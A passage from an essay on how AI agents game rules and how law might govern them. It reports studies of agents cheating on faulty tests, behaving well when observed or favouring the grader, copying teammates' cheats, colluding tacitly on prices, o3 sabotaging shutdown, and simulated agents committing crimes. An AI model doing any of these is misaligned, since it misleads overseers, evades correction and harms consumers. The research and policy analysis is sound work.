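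Some of the strongest models had the lowest cheating rates, which suggests that cheating is not an unavoidable result of greater capability. The rates also fell between generations. Claude Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Claude Opus 5.5, and Google's Gemini 4 models cheated far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI's improvement seems even larger, since METR's worst case in June was an OpenAI model, although the two tests differ. Ozer and colleagues found a similar fall between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol. Developers have evidently learned to reduce cheating, at least in situations that resemble these tests.

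The order of the leading models is less certain than the gap between the top and bottom models. Faisal gives the interval for Claude Opus 5.5 as 1.2% to 7.8%. Even with a low average, an agent may cheat often in a particular scenario. An agent with a rate of 0.8% over 25 scenarios could cheat in 20% of the runs of one scenario and never in the others, which would matter a great deal to a company whose work resembled that scenario. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers, so it has some interest in good relations with the companies whose models it ranks.

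These rates are also for agents working alone. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that agents that rarely cheat alone mostly do once they have seen a teammate's cheat.

### Why a low rate may not mean good conduct

An agent may behave well because it has recognised a test. In one experiment, Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7% when the prompt told it that someone was measuring its behaviour. The 34% may underestimate how often the model cheats when it thinks it is unobserved. If the model had already guessed that it was in a test in half of the runs without the warning, and cheated in only 7% of that half, it must have cheated in 61% of the other half. The warning might also have reduced cheating by making clear to the model that the shortcut was unwelcome.

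Researchers often look for test awareness by reading the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that models very rarely mentioned being in a test, but noted that a model might recognise a test without writing this down. This also makes it hard to compare models. Apollo Research, a safety group, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less than GPT-5.5 did, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The newer model may be worse at recognising tests, or it may recognise them just as well and mention it less.

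Training could also produce an agent that behaves well only for whoever is grading it. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, examined this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), which Rogero summarises. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from several stages of a reinforcement learning run and used invented documents to train each one to believe that its grader preferred one kind of behaviour and its users or developers preferred another. They then checked which preference each version followed. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of July 2026* (2026), o3 followed its grader's preference "more and more" as the run went on.

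The method is clever because it separates two motives that usually lead to the same behaviour. An agent trying to help and an agent trying to get a good grade will both write working code if the grader checks for working code. Their behaviour differs only when the grader rewards something other than what the user wants. A grade-seeking agent will be honest in a safety test that rewards honesty, so its score is little evidence of how it will behave when nobody grades its work.

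But the study covers one training run of one model, o3, which dates from 2025. The researchers also had to plant the beliefs, and an agent doing ordinary work may have no belief about a grader. The result shows that reinforcement learning can strengthen this tendency, but not that this explains the low rate of GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour partly reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed and reported it, which suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR says it could become more worried if future models show much less misbehaviour, since they may have learned to avoid detection.

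If high and low rates of cheating are both bad news, no result could count in a model's favour. Researchers need evidence that would distinguish honest agents from careful cheats. They could compare runs where the agent believes someone is watching with runs where it believes nobody is, and a low rate of cheating in both would be good evidence of good conduct. They could also search records of real work that no one had presented as a test, as Transluce did.

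Public complaints are weaker evidence, but they come from real use rather than tests. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified incidents reported by users. An AI classifier labelled 6.0% of them as reward hacking and 43.4% as overeagerness, where an agent does more than its user wanted. These figures can't be used to estimate how often agents misbehave, because nobody knows how many sessions passed without a complaint. They also probably understate gaming, because users easily notice an agent that changes too much but may never complain about a fake result that passes every check.

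## How gaming spreads among agents that work together

An agent that rarely cheats alone may behave differently once it can see what other agents have done. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2019) extends the four variants of Goodhart's law to groups of agents and describes five ways their interactions can go wrong.

- Accidental steering: several agents together push a system somewhere that at least one of them did not anticipate. Two simple pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other until an ordinary biology book cost tens of millions of dollars.
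- Coordination failure: agents with compatible goals get in each other's way. Research groups may compete so hard for grants that they have less time for research that would have benefited them all.
- Adversarial misalignment: one agent exploits another's weak spots. A chess program can learn which openings its opponent plays worst and choose those.
- Input spoofing: an agent supplies false evidence or hides true evidence, as when someone posts fake reviews to mislead a rating system.
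- Goal co-option: an attacker gains control of something the victim runs on or relies on. By changing a few labels in a model's training data, for example, an attacker can make the model much less accurate.

Most of these failures involve an attacker or agents that misjudge one another, but gaming can also spread by example. Manheim's closest example of this is academics who find new ways to weaken statistical standards, which the paper treats as accidental steering. Seven years later, Vaid, at Harvard Business School, directly tested whether AI agents copy one another's cheating.

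### Seventeen experiments on copying

Vaid ran 17 experiments, preregistering the design and predictions of each. The experiments used six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it worked. About 80% of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, so most of the results describe that model.

Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer. In nearly all the experiments, the instructions did not mention that the test was faulty. They forbade agents to alter or bypass tests or to write code for particular test inputs. An agent that couldn't complete the task as specified was supposed to write "ABORT" and explain why. Cheating therefore broke these rules, and an honest agent could either report the problem or submit correct code that failed the faulty test.

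When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 that shared a record of each teammate's code from the previous round. If code passed the visible tests, a program labelled it "accepted". In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% of agents cheated.

The increase came from the instructions, not from being in a team. The team instructions contained one extra sentence, which explained that the checker would accept code that passed the visible tests. When Vaid gave this sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated despite an explicit ban. Without it, only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated.

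In later rounds, 94% of agents cheated if they saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, compared with 4% if they saw only honest work. This gap may overstate the effect of seeing a cheat, because some problems may have been easier to cheat on, and teams working on those would have both cheated more and seen more cheats. Vaid addressed this by planting cheats in the record.

| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in the record | With one | With three |
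|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 resisted in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, and reported the faulty test each time. However, Vaid tested no other Anthropic model, and cites a study in which an earlier one, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. A company therefore can't assume that every model from the same developer will resist.

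Cheating also carried over to new work. Vaid gave agents a second problem in the same conversation, with an empty record, and 70% of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of those that had not. Most of the effect disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes. The rates were then 39% and 32%.

### Networks and warnings

Vaid tested how far cheating could spread in 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked on one problem and could see the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted honest agents submitted correct code. Where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

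Copying explains only part of this. The planted cheater's six neighbours made up about 3% of the live agents in its network, so most early cheats can't have been copied from it. Seeing honest agents fail probably contributed. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, while none did in teams of the same size with an empty record. The problem also mattered a great deal. The networks used two, and on one of them no agent cheated in 3,055 submissions.

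Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. In the networks, cheating after three rounds was 12% with warnings and 30% without them. In smaller teams with one unlabelled cheat in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated when they received no warning, 12 did after one warning in the team chat, and 2 did after two.

After reading a warning, 82% of agents still cheated if the cheat was labelled as accepted in the record, compared with 20% if it had no label. Where the honest agent objected also mattered. A note above its own code in the record made almost no difference. Companies that want agents to report problems should therefore give them a channel that their teammates read, and delay approval to allow time for objections.

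### Publishing a violation can teach it

Courts and regulators publish violations and punishments partly to deter others. Vaid's experiments suggest that this could backfire with AI agents. In one, the record included a notice that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and that the agent responsible had been penalised. The notice reduced copying from 96% to 68%. But 44% of lone agents cheated after reading how acceptance worked without seeing any cheat, so the agents would probably have behaved better if they had seen neither the cheat nor its punishment.

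Strict review did not stop cheating from spreading either. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Agents working alone cheated only 7% of the time, although that was in a different experiment.

Vaid favors the explanation that the "accepted" label acts as permission. This fits the results in which only the label changed, but it cannot explain why agents copied rejected cheats. A cheat in the record also shows agents how to pass a test that no honest solution can pass. In Vaid's first experiment, showing lone agents a working cheat, with no author or label, raised the number that cheated from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60.

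Publicity can also make exploits easier for people to find, which is why the IRS keeps its descriptions of abusive tax schemes vague. A company could similarly tell its agents that a cheat had been punished while leaving out the code. Vaid did not test this, but suggests that researchers examine whether removing rejected cheats from the record stops the spread. However, honest agents and their supervisors need enough detail to recognise the same cheat elsewhere.

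The experiments included no people, so they do not show that agents are worse than people in this respect. Vaid cites research in which people break rules more often after seeing signs that others have done so. Human programmers under pressure to pass the tests might also copy a rejected cheat.

### High prices without an agreement

The agents in Vaid's experiments broke a rule, but agents that watch one another can also defeat a rule's purpose while obeying it. Price competition is the best-studied example. American antitrust law aims to keep companies competing, but the Sherman Act's ban on cartels covers only contracts, combinations and conspiracies. Hovenkamp explains in *Algorithmic Price Fixing* that all three require an agreement between independent parties. A company that sees a rival raise its price and decides on its own to match the increase commits no violation, according to *Slaying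 the Pricing Hydra* (2026). Economists call this tacit collusion.

Agreement is therefore a proxy for the harm the law is meant to prevent. The proxy works well as long as competitors find it hard to keep prices high without talking to each other. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested whether language models find it hard to do this.

In one simulation, two companies selling similar products each left pricing to a separate GPT-4 agent for 300 rounds. Each agent received both companies' past prices and its own sales and profits, and could write notes for its own later use. The agents were not told how demand worked or that their rival was a computer, and they could communicate only through prices. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion.

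The economics of this market show why an agent might keep its price high. If each unit costs 1 to make, the demand formula that Fish and colleagues used gives the following profits.

| Prices | Profit per round |
|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47, the competitive price | 22.3 each |
| Both charge 1.92, the price a monopolist would set | 33.7 each |
| One charges 1.66 while the other stays at 1.92 | 41.2 for the cheaper company |

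A company that undercuts its rival earns 41.2 in that round instead of 33.7, a gain of 7.5. If the rival responds by permanently charging the competitive price, the company then earns 22.3 in every later round, a loss of 11.4 each time. Undercutting is therefore a mistake if the company values the next round's profit at more than (41.2 − 33.7)/(41.2 − 22.3), or about 40%, of this round's. Two companies that both understand this can keep prices high without communicating.

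Fish and colleagues ran the market 21 times with each of two prompts. One emphasised that the agent should not do anything to undermine profitability. The other mentioned that a company usually sells more if it charges less than its competitor. Prices were above the competitive level under both prompts, but they were higher under the profitability prompt, where they sometimes exceeded the monopoly price and total profits came close to a monopolist's. The findings also held with GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

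The agents' notes sometimes mentioned the danger of a price war. To test whether this concern affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices. But only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the original plans mentioned price wars, so the concern probably only partly explains the agents' prices.

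Human managers may reason as the agents do. Fish and colleagues cite a study in which managers with high cognitive skills preferred to maintain prices, while less skilled managers undercut competitors and earned less. If so, agents could spread tacit collusion by setting every small seller's prices as a skilled manager would.

### How much depends on the market

The main reply to these results is that real markets are less uniform. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the sellers in a similar simulation, using the open model DeepSeek-R1. They made some agents patient and others short-sighted by prompting them to maximise profit over different periods.

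| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to price data | 7% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| Two patient agents, one a larger model | 21% |

The results support a policy of keeping markets varied and competitors numerous, but one extra competitor may not be enough, since adding a third seller raised prices. A difference in model size also hardly helped, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed.

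What agents can see also affects the prices they set. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) examines a market with identical products, where the cheaper seller gets every customer and standard theory predicts prices near cost. Agents that saw the full history of their rival's prices and set a new price every period kept prices high. Agents that worked from summaries and updated their pricing plan only every 25 or 50 periods moved towards the competitive price.

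Bichler and colleagues then changed one feature at a time in a market with differentiated products. Hiding the rival's prices or summarising the history lowered prices the most. They ran each version only five times and the results varied widely, so the size of these effects is uncertain. But they are right that a regulator who audits only the model and its prompt could miss what keeps prices high.

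In one of their runs, an agent led even a simple program to charge high prices. The program raised its price by one step after a sale and lowered it by one step otherwise. From the third period, the agent matched the program's price, so both kept selling and the program kept raising its price. They reached the maximum allowed price in period 21 and stayed there.

These findings suggest that collusion is less likely in a market where sellers choose their systems independently and without much thought. But companies will tend to keep whatever setup earns the most. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) examined agents whose prompts were automatically rewritten to increase profit. These agents colluded more stably than agents with ordinary prompts, and continued to do so in markets with different demand. A company that optimises its prompts this way could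 end up with a colluding agent without anyone there intending it.

### What the law can reach

Prosecutors have made the most progress in cases where competitors share pricing software. *Old Crime, New Code*, a speech by Glad, the head of criminal antitrust enforcement at the US Justice Department, describes a settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends apartment rents. RealPage may now use only rental data that is at least a year old and must accept a court-appointed monitor. Even in such cases, plaintiffs have to show an agreement among the competitors themselves. In 2024, a court allowed a case against Yardi, another supplier of rental software, to proceed, but courts dismissed two cases about hotel pricing, mainly because the plaintiffs had not alleged such an agreement.

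Proving a hub-and-spoke cartel can be difficult because a pricing consultant has a legitimate reason to discuss prices with every client. Harrington (2026), in *A Data Analytics Company as the Hub in a Hub-and-Spoke Cartel*, suggests looking at how prices change as more competitors adopt the pricing software. He predicts that users' average prices will rise with adoption if there is an agreement and stay the same if there isn't.

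The law is harder to apply to independent agents that respond only to public prices. *When AI Agents Clash* describes an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which trading agents with a private channel immediately agreed on minimum prices. After the researchers removed the channel, the agents matched one another's prices "to the penny" through public listings. The private agreement resembles an ordinary cartel, but the price-matching looks much more like the parallel conduct that the law permits.

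Glad says that intent "travels with the human decision" to contribute to and rely on a pricing system. That would catch an executive who knowingly uses an agent to fix prices, but perhaps not one who only asks it to maximise profit. Sethi (2026), in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, argues that tacit collusion by algorithms already counts as a tacit agreement, and that courts could order companies to avoid anticompetitive algorithms without having to control prices. If courts accepted this argument, it would close much of the gap without new legislation. The Capitol Forum's *New Technologies, Old Assumptions* points out that tacit agreements are illegal in principle but increasingly hard to prove.

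Britain's Competition and Markets Authority may be able to remedy coordination through a market investigation without showing that companies reached a common understanding, according to its *AI and collusion* (2026). Investigators would still have to judge whether prices were too high. They couldn't calculate the competitive price as researchers do in a simulation, because nobody knows the demand formula for a real market.

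## Which parts of human governance need the governed to be human?

Other institutions besides antitrust law depend on ordinary facts about people. People dislike punishment, and each remains the same person from one year to the next. They act for reasons that a court can judge, and they need time to write a document. Where AI agents differ from people in these ways, an institution might fail even if it has a large budget and its own AI tools.

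### Fear of punishment

*Guardrails Between Agents* tested punishment directly. The researchers rebuilt a simulated town in which an earlier population of AI agents had turned violent and died out within four days. The rebuilt town had ten agents, all running on xAI's Grok 4.20 and each with its own personality profile. Every simulated hour, each agent took a turn in which it could talk, work, vote or use other tools. Four of the 39 tools were for committing crimes: punching, intimidation, theft and arson.

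A victim or witness could report a crime from anywhere in town. In one version of the experiment, reports were proven at rates that matched police figures from New South Wales, such as 30% for a punch. In the other, a signed record of every action made proof certain. Each proven report lowered the offender's Influence, a score that affected its pay. Each version ran five times, for two simulated days each time.

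| | Proof from witnesses | Proof from a signed record |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes | 154 | 118 |
| Reports | 50 | 39 |
| Proven reports, each leading to a sanction | 21 | 36 |
| Sanctions followed by another crime from the same agent | 18 | 31 |

One agent, called Anchor, received 54 of the 57 sanctions and committed 233 of the 272 crimes. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour, or about one turn. Only eight sanctions had no crime after them, and seven of those came in the last two hours of a run.

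Anchor's instructions explain most of this. Its profile included instructions to "manufacture productive conflict", including through "physical confrontations", and in its written reasoning Anchor treated a report as more conflict rather than as a setback. Punishment therefore gave Anchor more of the conflict it was instructed to seek. A person whose job was to start fights might behave the same way. Other agents received only three sanctions, far too few to show how an ordinary agent responds to punishment.

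The penalties were also too weak to deter a selfish person. By the researchers' rough calculation, intimidating someone gained 80 points of Influence, and a proven report lost the offender 210. But agents reported only about a third of crimes, so the expected loss was 69 points in the version with certain proof and 34 in the version with witnesses. For the expected loss to exceed the 80-point gain, agents would have had to report more than 38% of intimidations with certain proof, or about 78% with witnesses.

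A larger penalty might not have helped, because the agents seemed to pay little attention to Influence. In an earlier experiment in the same town, the researchers removed its effects in some runs. Crime was lower without them in three of the six pairs of runs they compared and higher in the other three.

The nine other agents committed 28 crimes when proof depended on witnesses and 11 when proof was certain, which looks more like deterrence. The researchers note that agents in the second version also read that "a reported crime is always proven", so that statement may have mattered more than the record. Deterrence in people also works through beliefs about risk, so the effect could still be real, but a difference of 17 crimes over five pairs of runs could also be due to chance. The paper cites another simulation, *Law in Silico*, in which agents committed fewer crimes when they perceived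 harsher punishment.

The researchers tested only one model, which they chose because it had behaved worst in the original town. They also designed the signed-record system that they recommend over punishment, although they registered their predictions in advance and published every run. Their results show that punishment can fail when an agent's instructions reward the offence, but are weak evidence that agents in general ignore punishment. The obvious person to hold responsible for Anchor is whoever wrote its profile.

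The last experiment in the series examined whether agents would turn against an institution that cheats them, as people may. The researchers divided the agents among three organisations and let one enforce the rules dishonestly. It upheld none of the 42 complaints against its own agents and all 55 of its false reports against innocent ones. The agents could have proposed removing a member of the cheating organisation, but none did. Agents from the two honest organisations filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, although none had succeeded. Two simulated days may be too short for a revolt, but regulators who rely on complaints and protest to expose corrupt officials should not assume that agents will complain and protest.

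### A lasting identity

Punishment also has to reach the right target. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a person who, in 2030, lets an AI assistant speed up their home internet connection. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and delegates some work to small open-source models. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because the network has been using a defence contractor's connection. By then the small models no longer exist, and nobody will claim the AI agent that approved the change.

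Arbel and his co-authors distinguish thin identity, which means knowing which person was behind an AI's action, from thick identity, which means knowing which copies and models belong together as one agent with one set of goals. Thick identity matters because a sanction deters only if it obstructs the goals of whoever made the decision.

They illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always gets the blame for what Betty does, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, Betty has no reason to stop. But if both twins are content whenever either gets what she wants, punishing only the guilty one achieves little, so a court would have to punish both. Copies of an AI model could resemble either pair.

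Evidence about how models treat their copies is limited. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when the prompt said this was the only copy and would never run again. Arbel and colleagues think this suggests some models extend concern for themselves to their copies. That is possible, but the added sentence also made the shutdown sound more dramatic, which could itself have changed the models' behaviour.

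The proposed solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a legal entity that people own and AI agents run. It could hold property, sign contracts, sue and be sued. The law would require it to disclose its owners. Official acts, such as signing a contract or selling an asset, would need a secure digital certificate. The owner would give this certificate to an AI manager, and the manager could grant limited permissions to other agents.

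The ownership record would solve the thin problem for anything done with the certificate. For the thick problem, Arbel and colleagues rely on self-interest and competition. Whatever an agent's goals, it needs money and computing power to pursue them. An AI manager therefore has reason to share control only with agents that have the same goals, since any others might waste or steal the A-corp's resources. A-corps whose managers choose badly would run out of money and disappear. Each surviving A-corp would behave like a single agent with something to lose, and a court could fine it without working out which copy did what.

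This avoids the philosophical question of what counts as one AI. But an agent that breaks into a network doesn't need to show a certificate, so much of the worst conduct could happen outside any A-corp. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary adoption would not be enough and suggest making it mandatory at points such as access to computing power and American markets. Competition also may not curb rule-gaming, because it removes A-corps that lose money, and one that finds a profitable lawful loophole will have more money than its honest rivals.

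A poor A-corp might also have too little to lose. Suppose an A-corp holds $20,000 and considers a scheme that earns $30,000 but has an even chance of causing $1 million of damage. If the damage happens, a court takes everything the A-corp has. If not, it ends up with $50,000. On average, it ends up with $25,000, so the scheme benefits the A-corp even though the expected damage is $500,000. A rule that every A-corp must hold more than $30,000 would make this scheme unprofitable, but a victim would still recover only a small part of the loss.

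*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets et al., 2025) proposes that the law could require agents to have registered capital or insurance. The model is the Roman peculium, a fund that slave owners gave to slaves so that they could trade, and whose value capped the owner's liability. The paper also warns that a sanctioned agent could clone itself and get new credentials, much as people sometimes close an indebted company and open another. Biology makes it hard for a person to escape a sanction by changing identity, but somebody would have to build and maintain an identity system to stop agents from doing so.

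### Reasonable people and guilty minds

Even a court that has identified the right agent may not know how to judge it. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, points out that negligence law compares conduct with that of a "reasonable person", and that most crimes require a "guilty mind". One response is to adapt these concepts, for example by developing a "reasonable robot" standard or defining intent for algorithms.

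Another response is to judge an agent's conduct as if a human had done it. California and New York laws on advanced AI models already refer to conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it. This avoids deciding whether an AI has a mind, but intent still matters. A person who takes someone else's suitcase by mistake is not a thief, so to decide whether an agent's act would have been theft, a court has to imagine what the human would have been thinking.

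Rules against gaming, such as Canada's general anti-avoidance rule for taxes, often depend on the purpose behind an action. If a company asks an AI agent only to reduce its costs, and the agent invents a tax scheme, a court would have to decide whether the company's purpose or the agent's counts.

Legal concepts of mind seem to be an obstacle that lawyers can work around. Courts can infer the purpose of a tax scheme from the scheme itself if its steps make no commercial sense without the tax saving. Legislators can also drop the question of fault, as Congress did with a penalty that applies even when a taxpayer acted in good faith, but such penalties also fall on honest mistakes. As Kolt notes, companies and governments have no minds of their own, and the law has dealt with them for centuries, with mixed success.

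Kolt raises the harder problem of agents that obey every law and still cause harm. Billions of agents might rapidly make small decisions that are harmless individually but destructive together. The pricing agents that match one another's public prices are a simple example. Training agents to obey the law would not help in such cases, because they already obey it.

Companies can cause this kind of harm too, and regulators have responded with tools such as market investigations, which do not require a wrongdoer. But a company's important decisions usually pass through a limited number of people, whom investigators can question. If thousands of agents each adjust a price many times a day, there may be no such decision to investigate.

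### Incentives, monitoring and enforcement

Employers do not rely on courts alone to control workers. They can offer incentives before the work starts, monitor it while it is under way, and enforce the rules afterwards. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) examines these methods through agency law, which covers people who act on someone else's behalf, and the economics of delegation, and argues that each method could fail with AI agents.

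Incentives work on employees because employees want money and want to keep their jobs. An AI agent may want neither. A developer could train it to value its own money, but that would give the agent a reason to put its interests before its employer's, which is the problem that incentives are supposed to solve. Many failures also come from a lack of competence, which incentives cannot fix. Gemini 2.5 Flash's failure to follow the EU law in its instructions may be an example.

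Arbel and colleagues disagree about money. They argue that an agent doesn't have to value money for its own sake for a fine to matter, because a fine that uses up its budget will obstruct whatever it is trying to do. Both arguments can be right about different agents. An agent that runs for years on its own funds has a reason to avoid fines, but one that works for an hour on its owner's account and then stops loses nothing when the fine arrives.

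Monitoring is difficult even with people, since employers often hire experts for work that the employers lack the skill to do or check themselves. Agents make monitoring harder because they work faster and produce more. The employer saves little by using an agent if a person has to check every step, but gaming goes unnoticed if nobody checks. Other AI systems could check quickly enough, but Kolt warns that they may fail in the same ways as the agents they watch.

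In other respects, agents are much easier to monitor than people. Software can record everything an agent does, and developers can read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, though that reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision. Researchers can also put an agent in the same situation hundreds of times and change one detail, as many of the experiments on cheating have done, which no employer could do with an accountant. An institution with access to the records might therefore know more about its agents than about its staff, but outsiders, including regulators, often lack that access.

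Enforcement usually relies on dismissal, legal penalties or a damaged reputation, and an AI agent may be indifferent to all of them. Switching an agent off may also be expensive if a business depends on it, and some agents have resisted shutdown in tests.

But sanctions can be useful without frightening anyone. Leibo and his co-authors list other purposes, such as removing a faulty agent from service and correcting its behaviour. Dismissing one dishonest employee leaves the others unchanged, whereas a developer that retrains a model can change every copy that runs on its servers. The correction may be incomplete, and Vaid found that agents that see a rejected cheat may copy it. Still, Kolt's argument is strongest against sanctions that depend on fear or shame, and much weaker against those that directly stop or change the agent.

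### When writing took effort

Some institutions can limit misuse without punishing anyone because abusing them takes a lot of work. A scientific archive can accept nearly everything it receives if writing a paper takes months. A government can invite the whole public to comment on a proposed rule if few people will bother. AI has largely removed the effort that served as an unwritten limit.

arXiv is a website where scientists post papers, often before a journal has reviewed them. Its announcement *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026) says that monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026, and that moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". From 1 October it limited each submitter to two papers a month, and described the limit as a stopgap. Submissions rose anyway, to a record 42,152 in October, as Times Higher Education reported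 in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

This doesn't prove that the limit failed, because submissions might have risen even faster without it. The limit is per person, so the total can grow as long as more people submit. At two papers each, 21,076 people could produce October's total. The limit works only because one person cannot easily submit as ten people, so it would be much weaker if agents could open accounts of their own.

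The American tax authorities have a similar problem with public comments. *IRS blitzed with AI-generated comments on proposed tax rules* (Cohn, 2026) reported in July that the Internal Revenue Service and the Treasury were receiving an overwhelming number of comments, often written by AI. Officials cannot safely skip the comment stage, because a court threw out the Treasury's 2019 regulation for doing so. Large numbers of comments could therefore delay rules that close loopholes, even if every comment is sincere.

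The two cases show that an institution can come under strain without any misconduct by an AI, because it relied on papers or comments taking effort to produce, and they no longer do. Neither case is evidence that AI agents game rules, since people decided to submit the papers and comments and used AI to produce them in large numbers. Many of the papers may be good, and a citizen who uses AI to explain a real objection to a tax rule is using the process as intended.

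### Holding the people responsible

The best reply to most of these worries is that people develop the models that agents run on, decide to use them and usually profit from them. Those people have names, fear fines and can explain their decisions in court. The legal scholar Jack Balkin, whom Arbel and colleagues quote, argued in 2015 that the key question for law is how to divide rights and duties among human beings when machines cause harm.

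American agency law already has suitable principles. It makes employers liable for wrongs they authorised and for harm caused by their own negligence in choosing, training or supervising workers. Kolt suggests a comparable rule for companies that design, deploy and supervise AI agents. Liability would fall on those who are best able to prevent the harm and can afford to pay for it.

Such a rule could work well even if the agent fears nothing, because customers can choose between models and developers can improve them. In Gray Swan's tests, the rate of cheating ranged from 0.8% of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. If each cheat cost an outsider $100 and the company using the agent had to pay, liability would add about 80 cents to the average run with GPT-6.2 Astra and about $63 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. That would give customers a strong reason to avoid Gemini 3.8 Flash and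 its developer a strong reason to improve it.

The effect depends on victims discovering the harm. If they can prove only one cheat in ten, the difference between the two models falls from about $62 a run to about $6, and a customer might accept that for a faster or cheaper agent. Legislators could compensate by raising damages, as they sometimes do for human offences that are hard to detect.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Developers could not escape liability by showing that nobody meant the harm, which would avoid much of the difficulty about guilty minds. But the draft is not law, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The clause also seems to fit accidents better than loopholes. If a user asks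 an agent for a way around a rule and the agent finds one, the action is hardly unintended, and it is unclear whether a government that loses tax revenue would count as a third party.

### When there is no suitable person

Sometimes nobody can find an AI agent's owner. Leibo and colleagues describe an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. An owner might also hide behind anonymous shell companies. Leibo and colleagues compare such agents to ships, whose owners have often been far away or hard to sue. Maritime law lets a court arrest the ship itself and sell it to pay the claim, even though nobody thinks a ship has a mind. A court could similarly seize an agent's money or order someone to shut down its software.

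Leibo and colleagues expect ownerless agents to become common, but they base this on examples rather than a count. An agent that uses a leading commercial model depends on the developer's servers, so the developer can at least cut it off. Agents built on models that anyone can download and run are harder to trace and stop.

In other cases several parties could be responsible, and the developer, the company that adapted the model and the customer may each blame the others or the agent. Ordinary agency law could make this worse, because a principal with less control over an agent is less likely to be liable. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver's warning that companies could then avoid liability "by failing to control the AI programs they operate". Strict liability would remove that incentive, though legislators would still have to decide who pays first.

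Owners can also argue that they could not have foreseen what an agent would do, since negligence generally covers only foreseeable harm. That defence should become less convincing, because many published tests have shown that agents under pressure to pass a check sometimes cheat. A company can therefore expect some cheating, even if it cannot predict the exact trick an agent will use.

Arbel and colleagues object more broadly that owners often cannot prevent the harm even when they take care. If a Walmart employee went on a murderous rampage, they write, it would be perverse for the law to punish only Walmart. The employee knows the plan and can easily stop, while the company would have to watch everyone constantly to prevent the attack. An AI agent's owner may likewise be unable to predict or check each decision.

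The comparison with Walmart is less persuasive for AI. Walmart cannot test an employee in a thousand simulated situations before hiring them, or retrain every employee at once, but a developer can do something close to both with AI agents. A company that has to pay for all the harm its agents cause may also decide not to use them for some jobs, which prevents harm even if nobody can control the agents. The argument for acting on agents themselves is stronger when they run for long periods with their own funds and little supervision.

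Liability is least effective against lawful gaming. Suppose a company's agent finds a loophole in a tax relief. The company is identifiable, has money and fears fines, but it has done nothing that a court can punish, and it has no reason to tell the agent to stop. Legislatures faced the same problem with human advisers long before AI. Having a human owner behind the agent makes no difference until someone amends the rule or a court applies a general rule against gaming.

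## Rules and institutions redesigned for AI agents

Before passing a tax relief, a legislature could run the same search for loopholes that a company's AI agent would run, and close any it finds. Schneier suggested checking draft laws this way in 2021, and Shelter Check proposed a version for tax law a year later.

### Searching a law before it takes effect

Officials would give models the draft and the laws it interacts with, and ask for ways to satisfy the text while defeating its purpose. Lawyers would check the most plausible answers, and drafters would amend the text. Fixing gaps at this stage challenges the premise that rule-makers repair them more slowly than agents find them, because changing a sentence in a draft can take an afternoon, whereas amending a statute can take years.

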